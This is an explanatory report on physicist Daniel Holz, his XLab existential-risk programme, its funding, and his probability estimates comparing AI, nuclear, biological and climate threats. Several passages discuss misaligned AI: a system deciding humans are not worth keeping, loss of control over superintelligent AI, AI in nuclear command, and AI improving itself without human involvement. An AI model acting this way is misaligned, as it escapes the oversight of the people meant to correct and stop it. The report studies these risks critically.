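The rest dealt with weapons in space, crisis communications, non-proliferation, research on the effects of nuclear war, and public pressure on leaders. Counts of the recommendations range from nine to 14, probably because the declaration lists them in nine paragraphs, several of which contain more than one.

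UChicago News reported that 13 laureates and 40 experts signed the declaration on the day. By that autumn, 129 laureates, 39 of them in physics, and 44 experts had signed. In October the university, the Bulletin and Norway's mission to the United Nations held an event in New York to promote the declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, thanked them in her speech and endorsed several of the same steps (*Keynote remarks at "Nobel Laureates and the Prevention of Nuclear War" Event*, 2025).

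There is little evidence that any government changed course because of the declaration. New START lapsed in February 2026, despite the signatories' most urgent request. They also asked states to support a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, but the UN had already planned it. Holz had not expected much within a year. He said that avoiding a return to nuclear testing would count as a win, and that the declaration would be a great success if it helped in any small way.

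It did lead to a second meeting in July 2026, when more than 200 people gathered at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence, for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. XLab was one of the sponsors and Holz attended, according to OSV News' *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a clarion call*. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* noted that the participants included AI experts from Anthropic and OpenAI. This time the assembly called for rapid action to eliminate nuclear weapons completely, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026).

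### Who pays for it

Much of XLab's known funding comes from two organisations concerned with existential risk. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit started by the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark. The other is Good Ventures, a foundation that made its grants on the advice of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
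| May 2023 | Good Ventures | $285,000 | Growing the effective altruism community |
| July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $380,000 | A postdoctoral fellowship, courses and the summer fellowship |
| June 2024 | Good Ventures | $301,800 | Building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks |
| May 2025 | Good Ventures | $380,800 | Building capacity to deal with risks from transformative AI |

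The 2025 figure covers two grants to support XLab, one of $244,728 to the university and the rest to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The four rows total about $1.35 million. Open Philanthropy had also supported the fellowship in June 2022.

The laboratory's stated purpose moved towards AI over these years, and the fellowship's subjects narrowed a year later. The money may not have caused the change, since students' interest in AI was growing too, but a small laboratory with few funders has good reason to offer what they want to support.

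### A new discipline

Holz eventually wants to create a discipline of existential-risk studies, with its own department and degrees. He told Frazier that he would like at least an undergraduate minor and perhaps a master's programme. For now, students at XLab usually concentrate on one threat and then go to graduate school in an established subject. He does not think Chicago can create the discipline alone, because that requires people doing the same work at many universities. He named Cambridge, Stanford and MIT as places where this work has begun.

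Cambridge is further ahead. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In 2025 the centre launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience, with about 30 students from 14 countries in the first year. It plans to take its first doctoral students in autumn 2027. Its researchers have worked inside government agencies and taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders to show the leaders how easily their decisions can make conflict more likely.

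The Future of Life Institute gave XLab its 2023 grant with an eventual minor in mind. In June 2026, XLab was still only planning to offer a degree programme at some point. That is not obviously slow, since Cambridge took 13 years to get from a research centre to a degree.

### Does it draw effort away from present harms?

Frazier raised with Holz a common criticism of this kind of work, that people should deal with immediate problems before unlikely catastrophes. Holz replied that nobody has to pick one disaster and work only on that. He added that the worst dangers from AI may not be far off, since mainstream scientists who know the technology well think some could arrive within a few years.

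The first part of his reply overlooks limits on time and money. A university or a government can work on many problems, but a student has only one summer for a project, and a grant can be spent only once. The second part is about how soon a danger could arrive, which doesn't show that it is likely.

XLab chooses its subjects by asking how catastrophic a threat would be, how likely it is and what anyone can do about it. Holz gave the example of a black hole drifting close to Earth, which would be a disaster but is so unlikely that XLab spends little time on it. Nuclear weapons and climate change easily meet these criteria, and both are present dangers. Tracking diseases through wastewater would also be useful in an ordinary epidemic.

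The criticism is stronger when applied to research on AI systems that do not yet exist. Without that research, the students might have spent their time on present harms, but the money might still have gone elsewhere, because these funders set out to reduce catastrophic risks.

### What has come of it?

Most of the evidence comes from XLab itself. Holz says that fellows rate the summer extremely highly and that some have gone on to AI safety laboratories, graduate school or pandemic prevention. *(Applications Open!) UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship 2024*, which was meant to attract applicants, quotes a past fellow who had known hardly anyone interested in existential risk before the fellowship and learned a lot about working independently.

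Holz told Shapira that one of XLab's students later "played a major role" in getting New York's RAISE Act passed, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He did not name the student or explain what the student did, so the claim rests on his word.

Open Philanthropy recommended support in four successive years, which is better evidence because an outside funder could have stopped. This shows that the funder was satisfied, but not that the fellowship changed anyone's career. Students who apply for ten weeks of research on catastrophes are probably already interested, and some would have entered the field anyway. To measure XLab's effect, someone would have to compare its fellows with similar applicants it turned down.

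## How dangerous does he think AI is, compared with other threats?

Holz thinks AI could end civilisation and wants governments to act on it. But he doesn't rank it above nuclear war, which he considers the clearest and most immediate danger. He usually talks about AI in combination with other threats, and his public remarks about it became more urgent during 2026.

### His statements since 2025

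In July 2025 Holz's list of threats included the fear that AI might decide humans are "too irrational and inefficient to keep around", according to the summary of the podcast episode *Existential Risk* (2025). The wording may be the programme's. This would be a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend.

He gave Shapira numerical estimates in February 2026. In June he spoke to Physics Today about "AI plus something else", and his examples included infrastructure and cyberattacks. At a press conference in Rome in July, after the second Nobel assembly, he called AI "a technology we do not understand" and said it was developing faster than people could comprehend, the Arms Control Association reported.

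The risk of human extinction from AI became front-page news in September, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

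An American news outlet then interviewed Holz, and the Chinese technology columnist 科技小蘑菇 (2026) relayed its 25 September report in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹*. Holz called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to that of the atom. When the interviewer mentioned an estimate of about 10% for the chance of extinction, he neither endorsed nor disputed it. He was glad that the world could finally start discussing such risks. The column gives his words in Chinese translation, so his exact English wording is uncertain. Its headline, which calls AI the atomic bomb of this era, is stronger than anything the column attributes to him.

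Holz was answering different questions each time, and only the February interview has numbers, so these remarks don't show a rising probability.

### Two estimates for two questions

Shapira first asked Holz for his "P(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability of catastrophe. Holz defined doom as the end of civilisation, in which some people might survive but without electricity, phones or working governments. He took the period to be about a century and counted every cause, not just AI. On that basis, he would be shocked if the probability were below 20%. His own estimate was a spread of values that peaked at 30 or 40%, perhaps 50%.

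Shapira later asked about "super intelligent, unaligned, uncontrollable AI" and how likely humans were to lose control by 2050. He gave his own estimate of about 50% and asked where Holz stood between 1 and 50. Holz said he would probably end up at 10 or 20%, with big uncertainties, and was open to a much higher number. Hearing Shapira's estimate first may have pulled Holz's answer towards it, which is another reason to treat his figure as rough.

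| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holz | End of civilisation, from any cause | About a century | Peak at 30–40%, perhaps 50% |
| Holz | Loss of control over superintelligent AI | By 2050 | 10–20% |
| Shapira | Loss of control over superintelligent AI | By 2050 | About 50% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction caused by AI | Within a decade | More than 10% |

Later in the interview, Shapira restated Holz's second estimate as a 10–20% chance of misaligned AI "extincting everybody". Holz didn't correct him, but his estimate was for losing control of an AI system, not for everyone dying as a result. He had already said that he was "more fuzzy" on what would follow a loss of control and would not say that everyone was then doomed. If half of such cases ended in extinction, for example, his estimate would imply a 5–10% chance of extinction.

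Holz's remarks about nuclear war are hard to reconcile with his estimate of 30–40% for all threats together. He told Shapira that fifty-fifty was, if anything, an optimistic view of humanity's chances of getting through the Cold War. Even odds over the 44 years from 1947 to 1991 imply a risk of about 1.6% a year, or 79% over a century. When Shapira suggested that nuclear risk might be about 1% a year and that humanity could muddle through, Holz called this very optimistic. But even 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, well above his estimate for all threats.

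The gap would be smaller if many nuclear wars would not destroy civilisation, or if Holz expects the danger to fall. He may also have been objecting more to the idea of muddling through than to the 1%. The simplest explanation is that he gave these figures in conversation without checking them against each other.

Other people's estimates can be much lower. A Lancet study listed malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century but rated both as unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). This doesn't directly contradict Holz, because extinction is a much more extreme outcome than the end of civilisation.

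### How he compares the threats

Holz puts nuclear war first because it is the easiest catastrophe to picture. A few individuals can each order a launch, and nobody can recall the missiles. He also thinks the Cold War provides enough history to start making real estimates of the risk. He sees a "cloud of uncertainty" around AI, but says the cloud is thinning each year as predicted problems begin to appear.

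He considers biological threats as serious as AI. His example is mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Nothing in nature has evolved to eat or fight them, so if they could reproduce, they might spread without limit.

Climate change is a slower threat. Shapira put the chance that it would directly kill half of humanity by 2050 at about 1%, against 20% for nuclear war. Holz agreed that the gap was large, but not that this made climate change a minor threat. Shapira expected technology to deal with climate change in time, and Holz asked why that wasn't equally true of AI. Shapira answered that people who lose control of an AI system don't get a second attempt. Holz replied that the same is true of the climate, because it takes decades to respond and by then it may be too late for a quick fix.

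### The interaction argument

Holz doesn't like ranking threats, because he thinks they make one another worse. He asked Shapira whether AI or nuclear weapons would have ended civilisation if an AI system controlling nuclear weapons launched them in error. He prefers to compare a world that has a given threat with one that doesn't, and ask how much all the other risks change, rather than divide up the blame. Climate change counts as a serious threat by this measure even if heatwaves and floods never kill most people. He calls it a threat multiplier, meaning that it makes other dangers more likely or worse.

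A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that are not Holz's, shows how this works. Suppose the risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is 10%. Two independent stresses, such as a climate-driven refugee crisis and unreliable AI in military warning systems, each have a 30% chance of occurring, and each doubles the nuclear risk if it does.

| Stresses that occur | Chance | Nuclear risk in that case | Contribution |
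|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49% | 10% | 4.9% |
| One | 42% | 20% | 8.4% |
| Both | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| **Average** | | | **16.9%** |

The same result in one line is:

$$0.10 \times (1 + 0.3)^2 = 0.169$$

Neither stress kills anyone directly in this example, so a list of separate threats would count both as zero and leave the total at 10%. The added risk is also hard to divide between the two stresses, because removing either one alone lowers the risk from 16.9% to 13%, a fall of 3.9 points, while removing both lowers it by 6.9 points, less than twice as much.

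The stresses may not be independent, because the breakdown of cooperation that worries Holz affects every threat at once. If the two stresses in the example always occurred together, the average would rise to 19%.

Holz has begun to turn this into what he calls a doomsday equation. He would write down each threat as a term, give it a starting probability that he can defend, and specify how the terms affect one another. The probabilities have to be informed judgements, because civilisation has not ended before and there are no past cases to count. He hopes the equation might eventually inform the Clock. Shapira suggested that the Bulletin publish a table converting the Clock's time into a probability, and Holz said he loved the idea.

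He told Shapira that the number for each threat sounds reasonable on its own, but that with "very mild couplings, things change radically". In the example, two mild stresses don't change the result radically. If each raised the nuclear risk by a fifth instead of doubling it, the average would be only 11.2%, and it would take ten such stresses to reach 17.9%. Holz may have more connections in mind, or loops in which each threat increases the other, but nobody can check until he publishes the equation. Some connections could also reduce risk. Holz himself says that the near misses of the Cold War led governments to build up arms control.

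The link he mentions most has a plausible mechanism. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present-day AI could amplify leaders' mental blind spots, flood them with information during a crisis and speed up escalation. Lin sits on Holz's board. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally describe two other scenarios, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. In Slovic and Lin's scenario, the AI can be fairly ordinary because the weapons already exist.

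### What the Clock statement leaves out

The board takes a similar approach to AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), it raised these concerns:

- Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, still "hallucinate" (make things up) while organisations build them into critical processes.
- The United States, Russia and China are adopting AI across their armed forces.
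- The Trump administration revoked an executive order on AI safety.
- AI could supercharge disinformation and so make it harder to deal with every other threat.
- People could use AI to design pathogens against which humans have no effective defence.

The board asked the three powers to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command, and called for cooperation to stop people using AI to create biological threats. It gave more detail on nuclear command in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026). The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that person. The board warned that relying too heavily on opaque AI systems would be dangerous even if a human made the final decision.

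Neither text mentions misalignment or superintelligence. Shapira complained that a reader would never guess from the statement that the board's chair put the chance of losing control of AI as high as 10–20%. Holz replied that the board does discuss misalignment, that this is one reason the statement treats AI as a growing concern, and that later statements would probably be more specific. He said he reads the board's calls for regulation and guardrails with the alignment problem in mind. He also promised to read the statement again.

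Shapira is right about the text. The board's specific requests concern weapons, pathogens and the spread of false information, and a government could grant all of them without addressing an AI system that escapes control. Readers who have only the statement can't know what Holz has in mind when he reads it.

Holz also repeated that the board does not make predictions. But the statement discusses mirror life at length, though nobody has made it, and calls it a potentially existential threat to all life on Earth. The board was reacting to a warning from scientists in nine countries. AI researchers had also issued warnings, so the board could have covered misalignment on the same basis.

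One reason for the omission may be that the board has been unsure what to think about AI. In February 2024 Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin, said of AI that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". Nor was the board yet convinced, she said, that AI was more than a tool people still control. Shapira played the clip to Holz and objected that people should give probabilities instead of waiting to be convinced. Holz called the criticism fair. He said the board had been weighing two views of AI, as a threat multiplier and as a superintelligence that acts on its own, and that Bronson would certainly accept there was some chance of the worst outcome. He also said his own estimate would probably have been different five years earlier.

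Their positions are two years apart and less opposed than they look. Someone who sees a 15% chance of losing control of superintelligent AI is not convinced that it will happen, but still has good reason to warn people, which is the Bulletin's job. At least one board member has gone further than the statement. Jon Wolfsthal, the nuclear policy specialist who joined with Holz in 2017, praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Holz said he basically agreed with the endorsement and its call for governments to act, and that it was consistent with the Clock statement. The call for action is consistent with the statement, but the board wrote nothing close to "almost certainly".

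### A pause, regulation and the companies

Shapira wants governments to pause developing advanced AI, or at least prepare to. Holz said he would have no problem with a pause and that it "would likely be better for the world". He was less sure that campaigners should "put all our chips" on it, given the enormous sums going into AI and the poor relations between the major powers.

Holz compared the choice to an old argument about nuclear weapons. Most people in that field want to avoid nuclear war, but some work for abolition while others want treaties that make the existing arsenals less dangerous. He thinks people should plan for AI development to continue, which means regulation, safety research and much more money for both. When Shapira proposed preparing the means to pause in case governments later decide to, Holz agreed that such common-sense steps were worth taking now.

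Holz doesn't think any single law would solve the problem. He mentioned New York's RAISE Act, similar efforts in California and the European rules as attempts worth building on. He also said the public could reasonably demand some assurance that companies' products will be safe.

He was more critical of the people who run the companies. He said many of them will admit the risks in private and have decided to accept them. He doubted that those with the most to gain should decide how much risk is acceptable. Some of them say they would welcome regulation if it applied worldwide, and others answer that a global agreement is impossible to reach or verify. Holz thinks governments should try anyway.

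Some people in the industry have since moved in his direction. On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Arms Control Association called the request vague. The Rome Declaration, which the Nobel assembly had issued two weeks earlier, was more specific, calling for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems. It also recommended measures to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop them. The declaration is close to Holz's position because it sets conditions on AI development without demanding that all of it stop.

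### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

Holz's comparison is mainly about scientists who build something powerful and then warn the public about it, as the Bulletin's founders did in 1945. He told Shapira that the parallel with AI researchers is "extremely instructive". He also likened the investment in data centres to many Manhattan Projects.

The racing is similar too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and argues that only money and physical limits hold them back. 科技小蘑菇 reported that by September, China and the United States had agreed to set up talks on superintelligence.

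The same column lists important differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built the bomb in secret, whereas private companies develop most AI and the technology spreads much faster. Nuclear weapons follow well-understood physics, while even the developers of a large AI model struggle to explain its decisions. There is an international agency for nuclear energy but none for AI.

These differences mostly make AI harder to govern. They therefore weaken the idea that governments can use arms control as a model for AI, but not Holz's case for urgency. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but AI is software that anyone with the files can copy. Data centres are at least large enough to find, and XLab's mapping project depends on this.

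The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest as evidence that AI is dangerous. When the Bulletin's founders issued their warning, atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. Nobody has seen an AI system do anything comparable, and the founders' accuracy about hydrogen bombs doesn't mean today's warnings are right. Bombs also have no aims, so we can learn little about misalignment from nuclear history.

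*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, a later and less direct harm than the explosions. This fits Holz's account of AI quite well, since he mostly expects it to do damage through other threats.

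### A sceptic's view

Ball rejects the whole debate about AI extinction, although he is replying to Coxon, Hubinger and the AI industry, not to Holz. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He says journalists assume that the people who build AI know best what it will do, and few ask where the claims come from. Decades of stories about intelligent machines have also prepared the public to believe them. In his view, the companies benefit because a technology that could destroy the world makes its builders look like geniuses, and because they present its progress as inevitable. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing of the debate instead of arguing over probabilities.

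This warning about relying on insiders is useful because building a system doesn't make someone an expert on its effects on society, and a company can profit from seeming to have dangerous powers. But a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true, so critics also have to examine the arguments for it.

Much of the criticism doesn't apply to Holz, because he is a university physicist and has himself objected to company leaders deciding how much risk is acceptable. His concern about AI in nuclear command also doesn't depend on superintelligence. The criticism applies better to his estimate of a 10–20% chance of losing control of AI. Holz told Shapira that he had read some of Yudkowsky's work and found many of the arguments compelling, but that he had much less expertise on this threat than on others.
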